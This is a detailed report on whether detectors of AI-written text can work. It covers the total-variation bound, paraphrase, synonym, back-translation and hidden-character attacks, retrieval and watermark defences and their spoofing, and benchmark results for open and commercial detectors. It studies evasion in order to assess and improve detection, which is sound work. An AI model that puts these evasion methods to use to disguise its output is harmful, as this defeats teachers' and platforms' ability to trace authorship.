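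### How rewording enters the argument

If rewording makes AI text more like what people would write on the same subject, the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of AI and human text falls, and so does the limit on detection. Suppose TV drops from 0.9 to 0.5. At a 1% false positive rate, the best possible detector could catch at most 51% of AI texts, down from 91%. To keep catching 91%, it would have to flag at least 41% of human texts.

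The amount of rewording needed to make AI text undetectable depends on how much it differed from human writing to begin with. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) gives a formula for the smallest share of words that someone would have to replace. If a model is never more than twice as likely as a particular human source to choose any given word in its context, replacing half of the words can be enough to make their texts indistinguishable. If the model can be up to ten times as likely, the share rises to 90%.

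However, a detector can also fail on text that is still quite unlike human writing. When Sadasivan and colleagues paraphrased AI text repeatedly, DetectGPT's AUROC fell from 0.965 to 0.252. A value below 0.5 means DetectGPT usually scored the AI text as more human than the human text. Reversing its scores would have produced an AUROC of 0.748, which the bound allows only if TV is at least 0.29. The paraphrased text still differed from human text, but in the opposite direction from the one DetectGPT is designed to detect.

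One program in the test by Krishna and colleagues detected paraphrased text better than the original text. RankGen, which scores how well a passage follows from its prompt, flagged 13.5% of GPT-2's original passages and 28.5% of the most heavily paraphrased ones. Krishna and colleagues attribute this to the paraphrases being poorer continuations of the prompt.

### How far apart human and AI text are

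The bound doesn't estimate TV for today's models, and nobody can calculate it directly because there are too many possible essays. Sadasivan and colleagues instead calculated TV exactly for three-token texts in an artificial language. They also compared GPT-2's output with the kind of web text it was trained on, sorting all tokens into five groups to make the calculation manageable. In both cases, larger models had a smaller TV.

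This supports their prediction, but the estimates for GPT-2 are probably much too low, because treating a fifth of the vocabulary as one word hides most differences between texts. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, quotes the GPT-2 estimates as roughly 0.2 to 0.4 and wrongly attributes them to GPT-3 models.

Detectors' results are a better guide, because TV must be at least as large as the gap between the detection rate and the false positive rate. In one of Sadasivan and colleagues' own tests, a trained classifier from OpenAI with a 1% false positive rate caught 100% of AI passages before paraphrasing and 60% afterwards. TV must therefore have been at least about 0.99 before paraphrasing and 0.59 afterwards. A detector that did worse on the same passages fell short of what was possible.

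Another objection is that the bound doesn't apply to language models at all. The developers of a well-known watermark pointed out that programs choose words using pseudorandom numbers, which are fully determined by a starting value called a seed. A model can therefore produce only a limited set of texts, and a person is extremely unlikely to write one of them by chance. On this view, TV is almost 1. Sadasivan and colleagues reply that a detector could exploit this only by working out the seed, which no practical program could do. Their reply seems right for ordinary detectors, which have no access to the seed.

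The prediction that TV will keep shrinking is less certain than the bound itself. *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) restates the argument and describes the goal of training a language model as convergence with human text. That description fits GPT-2, which learned only to continue text. But companies now also train chatbots to give answers that people rate highly, which may be nothing like what a student would write. A more capable model could therefore be easier to detect than an older one, unless someone trains it to imitate human writers.

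### The reply: more text provides more evidence

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accepted the bound but argued that it is too pessimistic when a detector has several samples from the same source. Their example was a Twitter account that might be a bot. Suppose a detector flags 55% of posts by bots and 45% of posts by people, which makes it nearly useless on a single post. Out of 300 independent posts, it would flag about 165 if the account were a bot and about 135 if it belonged to a person. Treating any account with more than 150 flagged posts as a bot would be right about 96% of the time.

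The number of samples needed grows in proportion to

(1/TV²) × log(1/(1 − AUROC))

where TV is the distance for one sample and AUROC is the target. Halving TV quadruples the number of samples, but as long as TV is above zero, enough independent samples will reveal the source. Schnell points out that this is consistent with the bound. Several samples together have a larger TV than one sample alone, so the limit on detection is higher.

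Chakraborty and colleagues also tested existing detectors on news and Wikipedia passages. AUROC rose from around 0.5 to 0.9 as the passages got longer. Paraphrasing lowered performance by about 15%, but longer passages remained easier to detect.

In another of their experiments, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it had two passages from the same source instead of one. If the scores followed a normal distribution, a second independent passage should have raised it only to about 0.81. Pairing also turns a limited set of passages into many more training examples, which may explain part of the difference.

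### What this means for a 500-word essay

A teacher usually has one essay to judge. Garland notes that if the whole essay counts as one sample, the reply provides no useful guarantee when TV is small. Chakraborty and colleagues instead count each sentence as a sample, and a 500-word essay has about 25. Their formula leaves out a constant, so it gives only a rough idea of scale. For an AUROC of 0.95, it gives a requirement of about 300 sentences, or some 6,000 words, if the TV of a single sentence is 0.1. If the TV is 0.3, the requirement falls to 33 sentences, which is not much more than the essay has.

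Those figures depend heavily on the assumption that the sentences are independent. Sentences in an essay share a writer, a topic and a line of argument, so each one adds less evidence than an unrelated sample would. Chakraborty and colleagues give a second formula for connected sentences, with the strength of the connection measured from 0 to 1. As an invented example, suppose an essay has five paragraphs of five sentences, with a strength of 0.5 within each paragraph. For a TV of 0.3, the number of sentences needed rises from 33 to 100. Adding more paragraphs of the same kind would raise it further, because the essay would contain more connected sentences.

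Sadasivan and colleagues objected that a teacher can't reasonably ask a student to write several essays for one assignment. Collecting the student's earlier work wouldn't solve this, because the calculation assumes that every sample comes from the same source. If a student wrote nine essays and a chatbot wrote the tenth, pooling all ten would make the chatbot's essay harder to spot. The earlier essays would be more useful as a record of how the student normally writes.

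Texts that mix human and AI writing need to be longer still. According to a theorem in *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025), if a share α of an AI text is human-like, the usable gap shrinks from TV to (1 − α) × TV. The strength of the evidence depends on the square of that gap, so a text that is half human-like must be four times as long to provide the same evidence, and one that is 80% human-like, 25 times as long. This theorem also assumes independent samples.

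Garland adds that a school has no single human lottery, because students write differently and the teacher may not know how a particular student writes. For any group of students, the bound can be turned around:

false positive rate for the group ≥ detection rate − TV between the group's writing and AI text

In Garland's example, a tenth of students write so much like AI that the total variation distance (TV) between their essays and AI text is only 0.05. A detector that catches 80% of AI text must then flag at least 75% of these students' own essays. It would therefore wrongly flag at least 7.5% of all students' essays, even if it never flagged anyone else's.

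Garland chose these numbers as an illustration, and nobody knows how many students, if any, write that much like a language model. False flags on a group's essays don't establish that its members write this way, since a better detector might tell the same essays from AI text. Still, a detector with a low average false positive rate can have a very high rate for a small group.

### Searching the provider's records

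Krishna and colleagues proposed a defence in which a company that runs a chatbot stores everything the chatbot writes. When a teacher submits an essay, a program searches the stored texts for the closest match and flags the essay if the two are similar enough. This method does not depend on AI text having a distinctive style. It should also match a paraphrased essay to its source, because paraphrasing changes the wording but keeps most of the content.

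The impossibility result covers detectors that examine only the essay. This defence can also consult the stored texts, so the result does not apply to it. The defence therefore does not contradict the result, although they wrote that it does.

In a database of one million AI texts, the search found 98.3% of paraphrased passages in the style of Project Gutenberg books and 90.0% of those in the style of Wikipedia, at 1% false positives. With 15 million texts, it found 97.3% and 80.4%. ChatGPT was getting about two billion visits a month in 2023, so one month of its output could be more than 100 times the size of the largest database in the test. The drop on Wikipedia-style text makes it uncertain how well the search would work at that scale.

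Storage would be a small problem, since Krishna and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT's output at the time would take up 5 terabytes a month. Getting every provider to take part would be harder, and it matters because each company can search only its own records. A search would also miss text from open models that people run on their own computers. Searching works best on passages of at least 50 tokens, and most essays are much longer.

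The search also raises privacy problems, because it could reveal something about other people's conversations. Krishna and colleagues suggested restricting it to trusted users, such as teachers, and returning only a yes or no. Providers would also have to keep text that users wanted to delete, at least for a while, though Krishna and colleagues thought European data protection law might allow this.

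Even a correct match would not prove that a chatbot wrote the essay first. Sadasivan and colleagues showed that if someone asks a chatbot to paraphrase a human-written text, the database will then contain a similar version. In their test, the search flagged the human original every time. They imagined a malicious teacher doing this to frame a student, but an honest student who asked a chatbot to improve a draft could be flagged the same way. They also found that repeated paraphrasing cut the search's accuracy from 100% to below 60%.

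### Watermarks

A watermark requires the provider's cooperation. The chatbot slightly favours certain words according to a secret rule, and a program that knows the rule checks whether those words are unusually common. Favouring these words increases the total variation distance (TV) between AI and human text, so the bound on detector accuracy allows very accurate detection of unaltered text.

Paraphrasing replaces some of the words a watermark favours. In the test by Krishna and colleagues, heavy paraphrasing reduced detection of watermarked GPT-2 text from 100% to 57.2%, still far better than DetectGPT's 4.6%. In the study by Sadasivan and colleagues, repeated paraphrasing reduced detection of watermarked text from 99.3% to 9.7%. The same researchers also imitated a watermark by inferring enough of its secret rule from a model's output to write text that the program wrongly identified as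 watermarked.

The European Union now encourages companies to use watermarks. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced a voluntary code that June to help companies meet the transparency rules in the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign must watermark AI text of at least 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026). The code makes it optional to keep the kind of records a search would need. Its first draft had required them "where necessary", according to the law firm Freshfields.

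## An experiment that altered human and AI text alike

Most tests of rewording alter only the AI text and compare it with unaltered human writing. But people also change their own writing before they hand it in, by running a grammar checker, pasting paragraphs between programs, or letting software rephrase a clumsy sentence. If an alteration makes all text look more like AI writing, a test that alters only AI text will show better detection but not the resulting false accusations.

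In *Attacking Only Half the Data* (October 2026), Shill and Nandi applied every alteration to both human and AI texts. They tested nine detectors that anyone can download and run, but none of the commercial products that schools buy. Their texts came from RAID and DetectRL, two English-language research collections that contain no student essays. The AI texts in both come from GPT-4 and older or weaker models.

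### The two collections

For *RAID*, Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) gathered roughly 2,000 human documents of each of eight kinds: scientific abstracts, books, news, poems, recipes, Reddit posts, film reviews and Wikipedia articles. Eleven language models wrote counterparts, and a program then made 11 altered versions of each human and AI text. The collection has more than six million texts.

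Dugan and colleagues tested 12 detectors, each with its threshold set to flag 5% of human texts. Replacing some words with synonyms cut Binoculars' detection rate from 79.6% to 43.5%. GPTZero's fell only from 66.5% to 61.0%, and Originality.ai's rose from 85.0% to 96.5%. A classifier that OpenAI had trained on GPT-2 text also improved. Dugan and colleagues suggest that this was because the program replacing the words used a language model about as old as GPT-2, which made the altered texts more like the classifier's training data.

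Developers have since trained detectors on RAID itself. *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (Dugan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which the best entries, from Pangram and the company Leidos, caught 97.7% of altered AI texts at a 5% false positive rate. Paraphrased texts were harder to catch, and Pangram detected 91.6% of them. However, the contestants had the code that produced the alterations, so the contest didn't test detectors on unfamiliar alterations. RAID also contains giveaways unrelated to style. For example, only the AI recipes had numbered steps. When the organisers removed the worst of these giveaways, the score of a classifier they had trained fell from 92.67 to 89.67.

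For *DetectRL*, Wu, Zhan and colleagues (2024) collected scientific abstracts, news articles, stories and Yelp reviews, and had four models write on the same subjects: GPT-3.5, PaLM 2, Claude Instant and Llama 2. When a program replaced words and characters in the AI texts, the average AUROC of the probability-based detectors fell from 0.78 to 0.39. Classifiers trained on the collection, including the altered texts, averaged 0.97.

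Wu and colleagues altered human texts too, but compared them with unaltered AI texts. Replacing words and characters in the human texts raised the probability-based detectors' average AUROC from 0.78 to 0.88, because it made those texts look even less like AI text. Shill and Nandi point out that Wu and colleagues also chose a new threshold for each condition, which hides any change in the false positive rate.

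### Nine detectors with fixed thresholds

Shill and Nandi took 1,440 human and 720 AI texts from RAID, each in its original form and in 11 altered versions. They set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of one half of the unaltered human texts, then checked it on the other half, where Binoculars, for example, flagged 6 of 720. They kept these thresholds for all the altered texts. This resembles a school's use of a detector, which has one threshold even though nobody knows which students have run their work through another program. Shill and Nandi repeated the experiment on the same number of texts from DetectRL, with seven alterations.

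Seven of the nine detectors are probability-based. They include Binoculars and three versions of Fast-DetectGPT, which differ in the language model that supplies the probabilities. Lastde tracks how word probabilities rise and fall through a text. The other two of the seven are older methods. One averages the log probability of each word, and the other uses the log of each word's rank among the likely next words.

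The other detectors are trained classifiers. RADAR's developers trained it against a paraphrasing program. The second is built on RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, and was trained on ChatGPT answers.

The table shows the share of RAID's AI texts that each detector caught at 1% false positives.

| Detector | Unaltered | Synonyms | Paraphrase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Binoculars | 74% | 30% | 68% |
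| Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-Neo | 69% | 22% | 59% |
| Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-2 XL | 58% | 23% | 53% |
| Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-2 | 38% | 11% | 26% |
| Lastde | 41% | 9% | 18% |
| Log probability | 21% | 9% | 6% |
| Log rank | 23% | 9% | 7% |
| RADAR | 24% | 16% | 21% |
| RoBERTa classifier | 23% | 17% | 19% |

Both classifiers missed about three-quarters of the AI texts before anyone altered them. Their detection rates could therefore fall much less than that of Binoculars, which makes the two kinds of detector harder to compare.

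### Why synonyms affect some detectors more than others

The synonym program replaced about a fifth of the words in a typical text. It kept the meaning slightly better than paraphrasing did, according to an automatic measure of similarity. After the replacements, the probability-based detectors missed between 57% and 78% of the AI texts they had caught before, while RADAR missed a third and the RoBERTa classifier about a quarter.

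Probability-based detectors are vulnerable to synonyms because a language model builds its text from probable words, and a synonym is usually less probable than the word it replaces. In an invented example, replacing a model's word that had a probability of 0.5 with a synonym at 0.05 makes the text ten times less likely at that point. A person might have used a word with a probability of 0.05 originally, and replacing it with one at 0.02 makes the text only two and a half times less likely. Synonyms therefore make both kinds of text look more human, but they usually change AI text more.

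Shill and Nandi measured each shift in score as a share of the original gap between the average human and AI scores. Under Binoculars, synonyms moved AI texts 0.74 of the gap towards the human side and human texts 0.30. Shill and Nandi state that AI text moved more than twice as far as human text, but among the probability-based detectors, their figures support this only for Binoculars and Lastde. For the log-probability method, the shifts were 0.93 for AI text and 0.77 for human text.

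Replacing words with synonyms made human texts look less like AI text too, so it caused almost no false accusations. The probability-based detectors flagged at most 0.3% of the altered human texts, fewer than before the change. Because both kinds of text shifted in the same direction, they also remained fairly distinct from each other. Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.85 on unaltered texts, 0.67 when only the AI texts were altered, and 0.80 when both kinds were. A school could not use this remaining difference to catch altered AI texts by lowering the threshold, because that would flag more of the students who had not altered anything.

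Shill and Nandi attribute the trained classifiers' smaller losses to their reliance on word choice and style, which synonyms mostly leave intact. RADAR's AUROC on the AI texts with synonyms was still 0.87, so those texts were well short of the point where the theoretical bound would make detection impossible.

Other work also suggests that classifiers respond to style, which sometimes leads them to misclassify human writing. Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, studied another classifier built on RoBERTa, which wrongly flagged 76.3% of formal human writing. When they asked a language model to make AI text sound more human, the text had more varied verbs and became easier to detect.

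The difference between the two kinds of detector is less clear outside RAID. On DetectRL, word replacement cut the detection rate from 17% to 2% for the RoBERTa classifier, from 73% to 21% for Binoculars, and from 41% to 28% for RADAR. The RoBERTa classifier's loss was proportionally the largest. Word replacement also badly weakened the classifiers that Peng and colleagues tested on school essays.

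Training probably matters as much as the type of detector. Wu and colleagues trained one RoBERTa classifier on unaltered AI texts and another on texts with replaced words and characters, then tested both on texts with the same kind of replacements. The classifier trained on unaltered texts had an F1 score of 64, and the other scored 99. F1 combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct, and its maximum is 100. A classifier may therefore withstand an alteration because it was trained on similar text, whatever features it uses.

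### How paraphrasing raised AUROC but lowered detection

For the paraphrase test, Shill and Nandi used texts that had gone once through the paraphrasing program Krishna and colleagues built in 2023. In Krishna and colleagues' study, that program could leave DetectGPT almost unable to recognise AI text. The detection rate of Binoculars, a newer detector, fell only from 74% to 68%. Yet its AUROC rose from 0.854 to 0.935, which would normally indicate that paraphrased text is easier to detect. All nine detectors caught fewer texts after paraphrasing, but AUROC also rose for all three versions of Fast-DetectGPT and for the RoBERTa classifier.

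Both results are possible because AUROC depends on every score, while the detection rate depends only on how many AI texts score above the threshold. The following scores for 100 human texts and 100 AI texts are invented to illustrate this.

| Score | Human texts | AI texts | Paraphrased AI texts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 60 | 18 | 4 |
| Middle | 30 | 6 | 12 |
| High, but under the threshold | 9 | 2 | 16 |
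| Over the threshold | 1 | 74 | 68 |

Before paraphrasing, most of the AI texts have very high scores, but 18 score as low as typical human writing. Paraphrasing raises the scores of most of those 18 above those of many human texts, so AUROC rises from 0.85 to 0.93. However, hardly any of the 18 cross the threshold, and a few texts that were above it drop just below, so the detection rate falls from 74% to 68%.

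Shill and Nandi found that paraphrasing made the real AI scores more uniform in this way. They concluded that the paraphrasing program replaces the original model's style with its own, which detectors can also recognise. The texts with low scores probably came mainly from older models whose writing Binoculars could barely distinguish from human writing.

They also concluded that this paraphraser no longer evades most detectors. That is fair for Binoculars and the larger versions of Fast-DetectGPT, but Lastde lost more than half of its detections and the log-probability method lost about 70%. On DetectRL, the same paraphraser raised the detection rate of five detectors and lowered it for only three. Other kinds of paraphrasing reduced detection more. Translating the AI texts into another language and back cut Binoculars' detection rate on DetectRL from 73% to 9%. Shill and Nandi also cite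 work in which paraphrasers trained specifically for evasion reduced detection to almost nothing.

People who paraphrased their own writing would run a higher risk of a false accusation. Binoculars flagged 14% of RAID's human texts after paraphrasing, up from about 1%, and Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-Neo flagged 20%. RADAR had the worst result, on DetectRL texts that a program had translated into another language and back. It flagged 43% of the AI texts and 37% of the human ones, so a flag was almost no evidence that AI had written a text. In the usual comparison, between altered AI text and unaltered human text, its AUROC had risen from 0.92 to 0.96.

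Park and Kim (2026), in *Relational Over-Regularization*, found even higher rates when a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, paraphrased the texts. Their detector, which compares the similarity of neighbouring sentences, flagged 88% of the human texts that Claude had paraphrased. The percentages suggest there were only about 51 such texts. The detector's overall accuracy was still 90.6% because most of the texts in the test were AI texts.

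### Invisible changes to human text

Some of the alterations were invisible to a reader. One inserted formatting characters that take up no space on the page, and another replaced letters with look-alikes from other alphabets.

The log-probability method's AUROC on RAID rose from 0.75 to nearly 1 when only the AI texts contained hidden characters. But at the same threshold, it also flagged 98% of the human texts that contained them, and its AUROC was only 0.58 when both kinds of text did. The log-rank method flagged 81% of those human texts, and Binoculars flagged 62%. On DetectRL, the log-probability and log-rank methods flagged all 1,440 human texts with hidden characters.

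This is probably because the same hidden character recurs throughout the text. A language model soon starts to predict it, so the average probability rises no matter who wrote the words. By contrast, the two trained classifiers flagged none of the altered texts, human or AI.

Shill and Nandi also ran Fast-DetectGPT with a pair of larger Falcon models, which its developers recommend. This version did slightly better on unaltered RAID texts, with an AUROC of 0.85 instead of 0.83, but it flagged 99.9% of the human texts with hidden characters, compared with 2% for the version with GPT-Neo.

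The program put hidden characters throughout each text. A student who copies a paragraph from a web page would probably pick up far fewer, and the experiment doesn't show how many it takes to cause a false accusation.

Schools and vendors can prevent the problem by cleaning text before scoring it. Shill and Nandi wrote a program that removes hidden characters, restores ordinary letters and standardises formatting. It returned 97% of the texts with hidden characters to exactly their original form, and the log-probability method's false positive rate fell from 98.5% to 1.0%. On texts with look-alike letters, the nine detectors regained 86% to 104% of their original detection rates.

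Cleaning the texts more thoroughly, with a much longer list of look-alike characters, gave worse results. It changed 15% of texts that nobody had altered, compared with 3% for the short list, and raised the false positive rates of four detectors.

Some commercial products may already clean their input, as Pangram did in the 2025 contest. In the 2024 test by Dugan and colleagues, swapping in look-alike letters barely affected GPTZero but cut Originality.ai's detection rate from 85.0% to 9.3%.

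Cleaning did not help with texts altered by synonyms or paraphrasing. A program can safely delete hidden characters because they don't belong in an essay. It cannot reverse a synonym swap in the same way, since a synonym is an ordinary word and the text doesn't show whether it replaced another word, or which one.

Shill and Nandi tried to make detection harder to evade by having a program paraphrase each text five times and scoring the results. They reasoned that someone trying to evade detection could not control what the paraphraser would write. In a test on 100 human and 100 AI texts, this method lowered Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC from 0.95 to 0.81, because the paraphrasing erased much of the difference between the two kinds of text.

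Across the two collections, AUROC rose in 39 of 162 combinations of detector and alteration when altered AI text was compared with unaltered human text, as is usual. None of the 39 was still a significant improvement when the human texts were altered in the same way. Earlier reports that an alteration made AI text easier to detect, including the 2024 results for Originality.ai, may therefore partly reflect alterations that made detectors more likely to flag any text, human or AI.

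### Short passages

Shill and Nandi cut a fifth of the RAID texts to 200, 100 and 50 words. At 50 words, RADAR caught 74% of AI texts, up from 24%, but it also flagged 61% of human ones. If half of a set of 50-word passages were AI-written, only about 55% of RADAR's flags would be correct.

RADAR evidently gives short texts higher scores whether a person or an AI wrote them, and Shill and Nandi set its threshold using full-length texts. A separate threshold for short passages would reduce the false accusations, but it would also remove most of the apparent gain in detection.

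Other detectors behaved differently. Fast-DetectGPT's detection rate fell from 72% to 32% at 50 words because the shorter text provided less evidence, but its false positive rate stayed at 1%. Binoculars did about equally well at every length.

Park and Kim's detector had the same weakness as RADAR. It flagged 0.66% of human documents in their standard test, but between 64% and 71% of those under 500 characters in two of three tests. A text that short, about 80 words, has too few sentences for a detector that relies on patterns between them. The detector also flagged 25% of human news articles, which tend to follow a formula.

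A short exam answer or discussion post can easily be under 80 words. Turnitin and Pangram don't score texts below a minimum length, but someone who runs an open detector has to set their own minimum.

### Text from models without chat training

For eight of the nine detectors, performance depended more on which language model wrote the text than on any alteration. Binoculars separated one set of ChatGPT texts from human writing perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. On one set of texts from MPT, an open model, its AUROC was 0.43, slightly worse than chance.

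The texts hardest to detect came from base models, which, like GPT-2, have not had the extra training in following instructions that turns a model into a chat assistant. In the test by Dugan and colleagues, GPTZero caught 95.6% of texts from the chat version of Mistral 7B but only 28.9% of those from its base version.

Newer commercial detectors show the same pattern. *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on text from the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B. GPTZero gave the base model's text a 96.7% probability of being human, compared with 30.3% for the instruction-tuned model's. Pangram's figures were 98.8% and 17.1%. This suggests that the detectors respond to the habits of chat assistants more than to machine authorship in general.

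Base-model text can be detected. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) describes a detector, trained partly on such text, that classified it with 97.33% accuracy, its lowest score for any version of the model. Commercial detectors may do badly on base models simply because they were trained mostly on text from chat assistants, the tools nearly all students use.

On text from current assistants, the commercial products do much better than the open detectors did on RAID. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on 200 human texts from RAID and 200 AI texts from GPT-5.3, Gemini 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Both products classified all 400 correctly. The test included no reworded texts, and the human half was probably easy for Pangram, which had trained on RAID documents for the 2025 contest.

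## Commercial detectors on plain and style-imitating AI text, 2025 and 2026

The open detectors in Shill and Nandi's experiment missed much of the unaltered AI text. Commercial products did far better in three studies from 2025 and 2026, making few errors on undisguised AI text. They missed more when a language model imitated a particular author, and one product missed over half of the AI text that a rewriting service had altered.

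### Six genres and four language models

Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago ran the Becker Friedman Institute study that found commercial detectors more accurate than open-source ones. They collected 1,992 human passages written before 2020: 1,000 excerpts from old novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. Four language models (GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each wrote a counterpart of similar length for every passage, producing 7,968 AI texts in total.

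The commercial detectors were Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai, and the free one was a classifier OpenAI had trained on GPT-2 text. Each detector scores a text between 0 and 1. For each genre, Jabarian and Imas found the threshold that maximized the difference between a detector's detection rate and its false positive rate. The table shows the errors at those thresholds, with the rate of missed AI texts averaged over the four language models.

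| Genre | Average words | Pangram: human flagged | Pangram: AI missed | GPTZero: human flagged | GPTZero: AI missed | Originality.ai: human flagged | Originality.ai: AI missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon reviews | 80 | 0.5% | 0.4% | 2.4% | 3.3% | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Restaurant reviews | 133 | 0.8% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 4.0% | 2.2% | 3.3% |
| Blog posts | 199 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 2.4% | 0% | 0.7% |
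| News articles | 460 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Résumés | 790 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Novel excerpts | 967 | 0% | 0% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

All three products made most of their errors on the short texts. OpenAI's old classifier was too inaccurate to be useful at any length. It flagged 31% to 78% of the human passages as AI-written, depending on the genre.

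These figures somewhat overstate the detectors' accuracy, because Jabarian and Imas chose the thresholds using the same texts on which they counted the errors. Pangram's best threshold was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels. A school has to pick a threshold without knowing who wrote the essays, so it would be unlikely to pick those values.

Chicago Booth's *Do AI Detectors Work Well Enough to Trust?* gives miss rates at fixed thresholds. With a threshold of 0.5 for every genre, Pangram flagged no human text and missed 1.3% to 2.7% of the AI texts, depending on which model wrote them. GPTZero flagged 0.7% of the human texts and missed 0.3% to 2.9% of the AI texts. Averaged over the four models, GPTZero missed slightly fewer AI texts than Pangram.

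The fixed threshold hurt Originality.ai the most. At that threshold, Originality.ai missed 37% of the texts by Claude Opus 4. Yet its AUROC was at least 0.98 for every combination of genre and model, which means it nearly always scored AI text above human text. Many AI texts still got low scores, and the best threshold for novels was 0.003. Someone who reads the score as the probability that AI wrote a text would therefore miss many AI texts.

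Jabarian and Imas also tested about 160 passages of under 50 words from each source. Pangram flagged at most 2.5% of the human passages in any genre, and GPTZero at most 3.3%. GPTZero missed up to 20% of the AI reviews and blog posts, and Pangram up to 7%. Pangram's worst result was a 22% miss rate on short news items by Claude Opus 4, which is probably two misses, since the percentages imply that there were only nine items. Originality.ai returned no score for some of the passages.

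Some of the very short AI passages may have been too easy to detect. One sample in the paper was supposed to be the counterpart to a blog post, but it is plainly a refusal, in which Claude Sonnet 4 declines to write jokes about people with dwarfism. Pangram now requires at least 75 words, which rules out texts this short.

### Fixing the false positive rate first

Detectors are hard to compare when their false positive rates differ. Jabarian and Imas proposed a "policy cap" to address this. An institution decides what share of human texts it is prepared to flag, such as 0.5%, and adjusts each detector's threshold to stay within that limit on texts known to be human. It then compares how much AI text each detector misses. This is the same idea as measuring detection at 1% false positives, except that the institution chooses the percentage based on how harmful it thinks a false accusation would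 be.

The table shows the share of AI texts missed under two caps.

| Language model | Pangram, 0.5% cap | Pangram, 1% cap | Originality.ai, 0.5% cap | Originality.ai, 1% cap | GPTZero, 0.5% cap | GPTZero, 1% cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 7.2% | 3.6% | 100% | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.4% | 0.2% | 23.0% | 13.7% | 100% | 2.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 9.6% | 5.4% | 100% | 0.9% |
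| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 100% | 1.5% |

Pangram did so well because it gave hardly any human passage a high score. At a threshold of 0.5, it flagged none of the 1,992 human passages, while a 0.5% cap on false positives allows about ten. Jabarian and Imas could therefore lower the threshold, and Pangram then caught most of the AI texts it had missed.

GPTZero missed 100% of the AI texts under the 0.5% cap because it gives most texts a score very close to 0 or 1. At every threshold Jabarian and Imas set between 0.1 and 0.9, it wrongly flagged the same 14 human passages, or 0.7%. To get the false positive rate below 0.5%, they had to raise the threshold so far that GPTZero no longer flagged anything, human or AI. Under the 1% cap, which allows those 14 false positives, it flagged at least 97% of the texts from every model.

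GPTZero exceeded the stricter cap on false positives by about four passages. With a sample of this size, its actual false positive rate could plausibly be between 0.4% and 1.2%, and a second sample might have put it under the cap. Originality.ai failed more clearly. Its scores are spread out enough that the threshold can be adjusted, but at the setting that lowered its false positive rate to about 0.5%, it missed nearly a quarter of the texts by Claude Opus 4.

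Jabarian and Imas also tried a 0.01% cap on false flags, which is stricter than their sample can measure, because one false flag among 1,992 passages is already 0.05%. At that setting, Pangram made one false flag and missed between 1% and 2% of the AI texts.

A cap on the false positive rate holds only for writing similar to the writing used to set it. Half of the human passages in this test were excerpts from novels, which the commercial detectors seldom flagged, so a threshold that keeps the average rate at 0.5% could still produce a higher rate for short reviews. To apply the method, a school would need a large set of its own students' essays from before ChatGPT. Jabarian and Imas recommend a low cap in education, partly because they expect it to protect students who use AI only to correct their grammar. But they measured the cap on text written without AI, so it doesn't limit how often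 a detector flags AI-edited text.

### One rewriting service, very different results

Jabarian and Imas next put every AI passage through a rewriting service and ran the detectors on the results. When their figures are weighted by the number of passages in each genre, Pangram missed 0.9% of the rewritten texts, Originality.ai about 5% and GPTZero about 56%. GPTZero had missed 1.4% before the rewriting, at its best thresholds. Its miss rate on the rewritten texts ranged from 26% to 77%, depending on the genre and the language model.

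GPTZero and Pangram performed similarly on plain AI text. Their difference on the rewritten texts may come from training. Pangram may have trained on text from this service or similar ones, and when Wu and colleagues trained a classifier on altered text, it became much better at recognising the same kind of alteration.

If so, its advantage would not hold against every rewriting service. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026), Pangram and GPTZero each detected fewer than 4% of AI-rewritten scientific abstracts after one such service had processed them.

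The service in the Chicago test also damaged some of the texts. In the paper's sample, Claude Sonnet 4 had written a news item about a failed vote in the North Dakota senate. The rewritten version added a state employee who testified, and it presented the vote's outcome as the result of "a recent court loss". A teacher who knew the subject would have questioned the text whatever its detector score. Jabarian and Imas did not measure how often rewriting introduced such errors, so it is unclear how many of the texts GPTZero missed would have been good enough to hand in.

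### Imitations of 99 authors

Epoch AI tested the versions of the same three products that were on sale in June 2026. Its human texts were 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 well-known authors, divided equally between blogging, fiction and scientific writing. All of them predated ChatGPT.

Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then each wrote two passages for every author. For one, the model read samples of the author's work and wrote something new in the same style. For the other, it was given only a short, plain request for a piece on the same topic. There were 297 passages of each kind. Because the topics and models were the same for both, any difference in detection should come from the imitation.

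| Texts | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human passages flagged, out of 495 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Plain AI passages missed, out of 297 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Imitations missed, out of 297 | 30 | 32 | 53 |
| Fiction imitations missed, out of 99 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Blog imitations missed, out of 99 | 4 | 6 | 19 |
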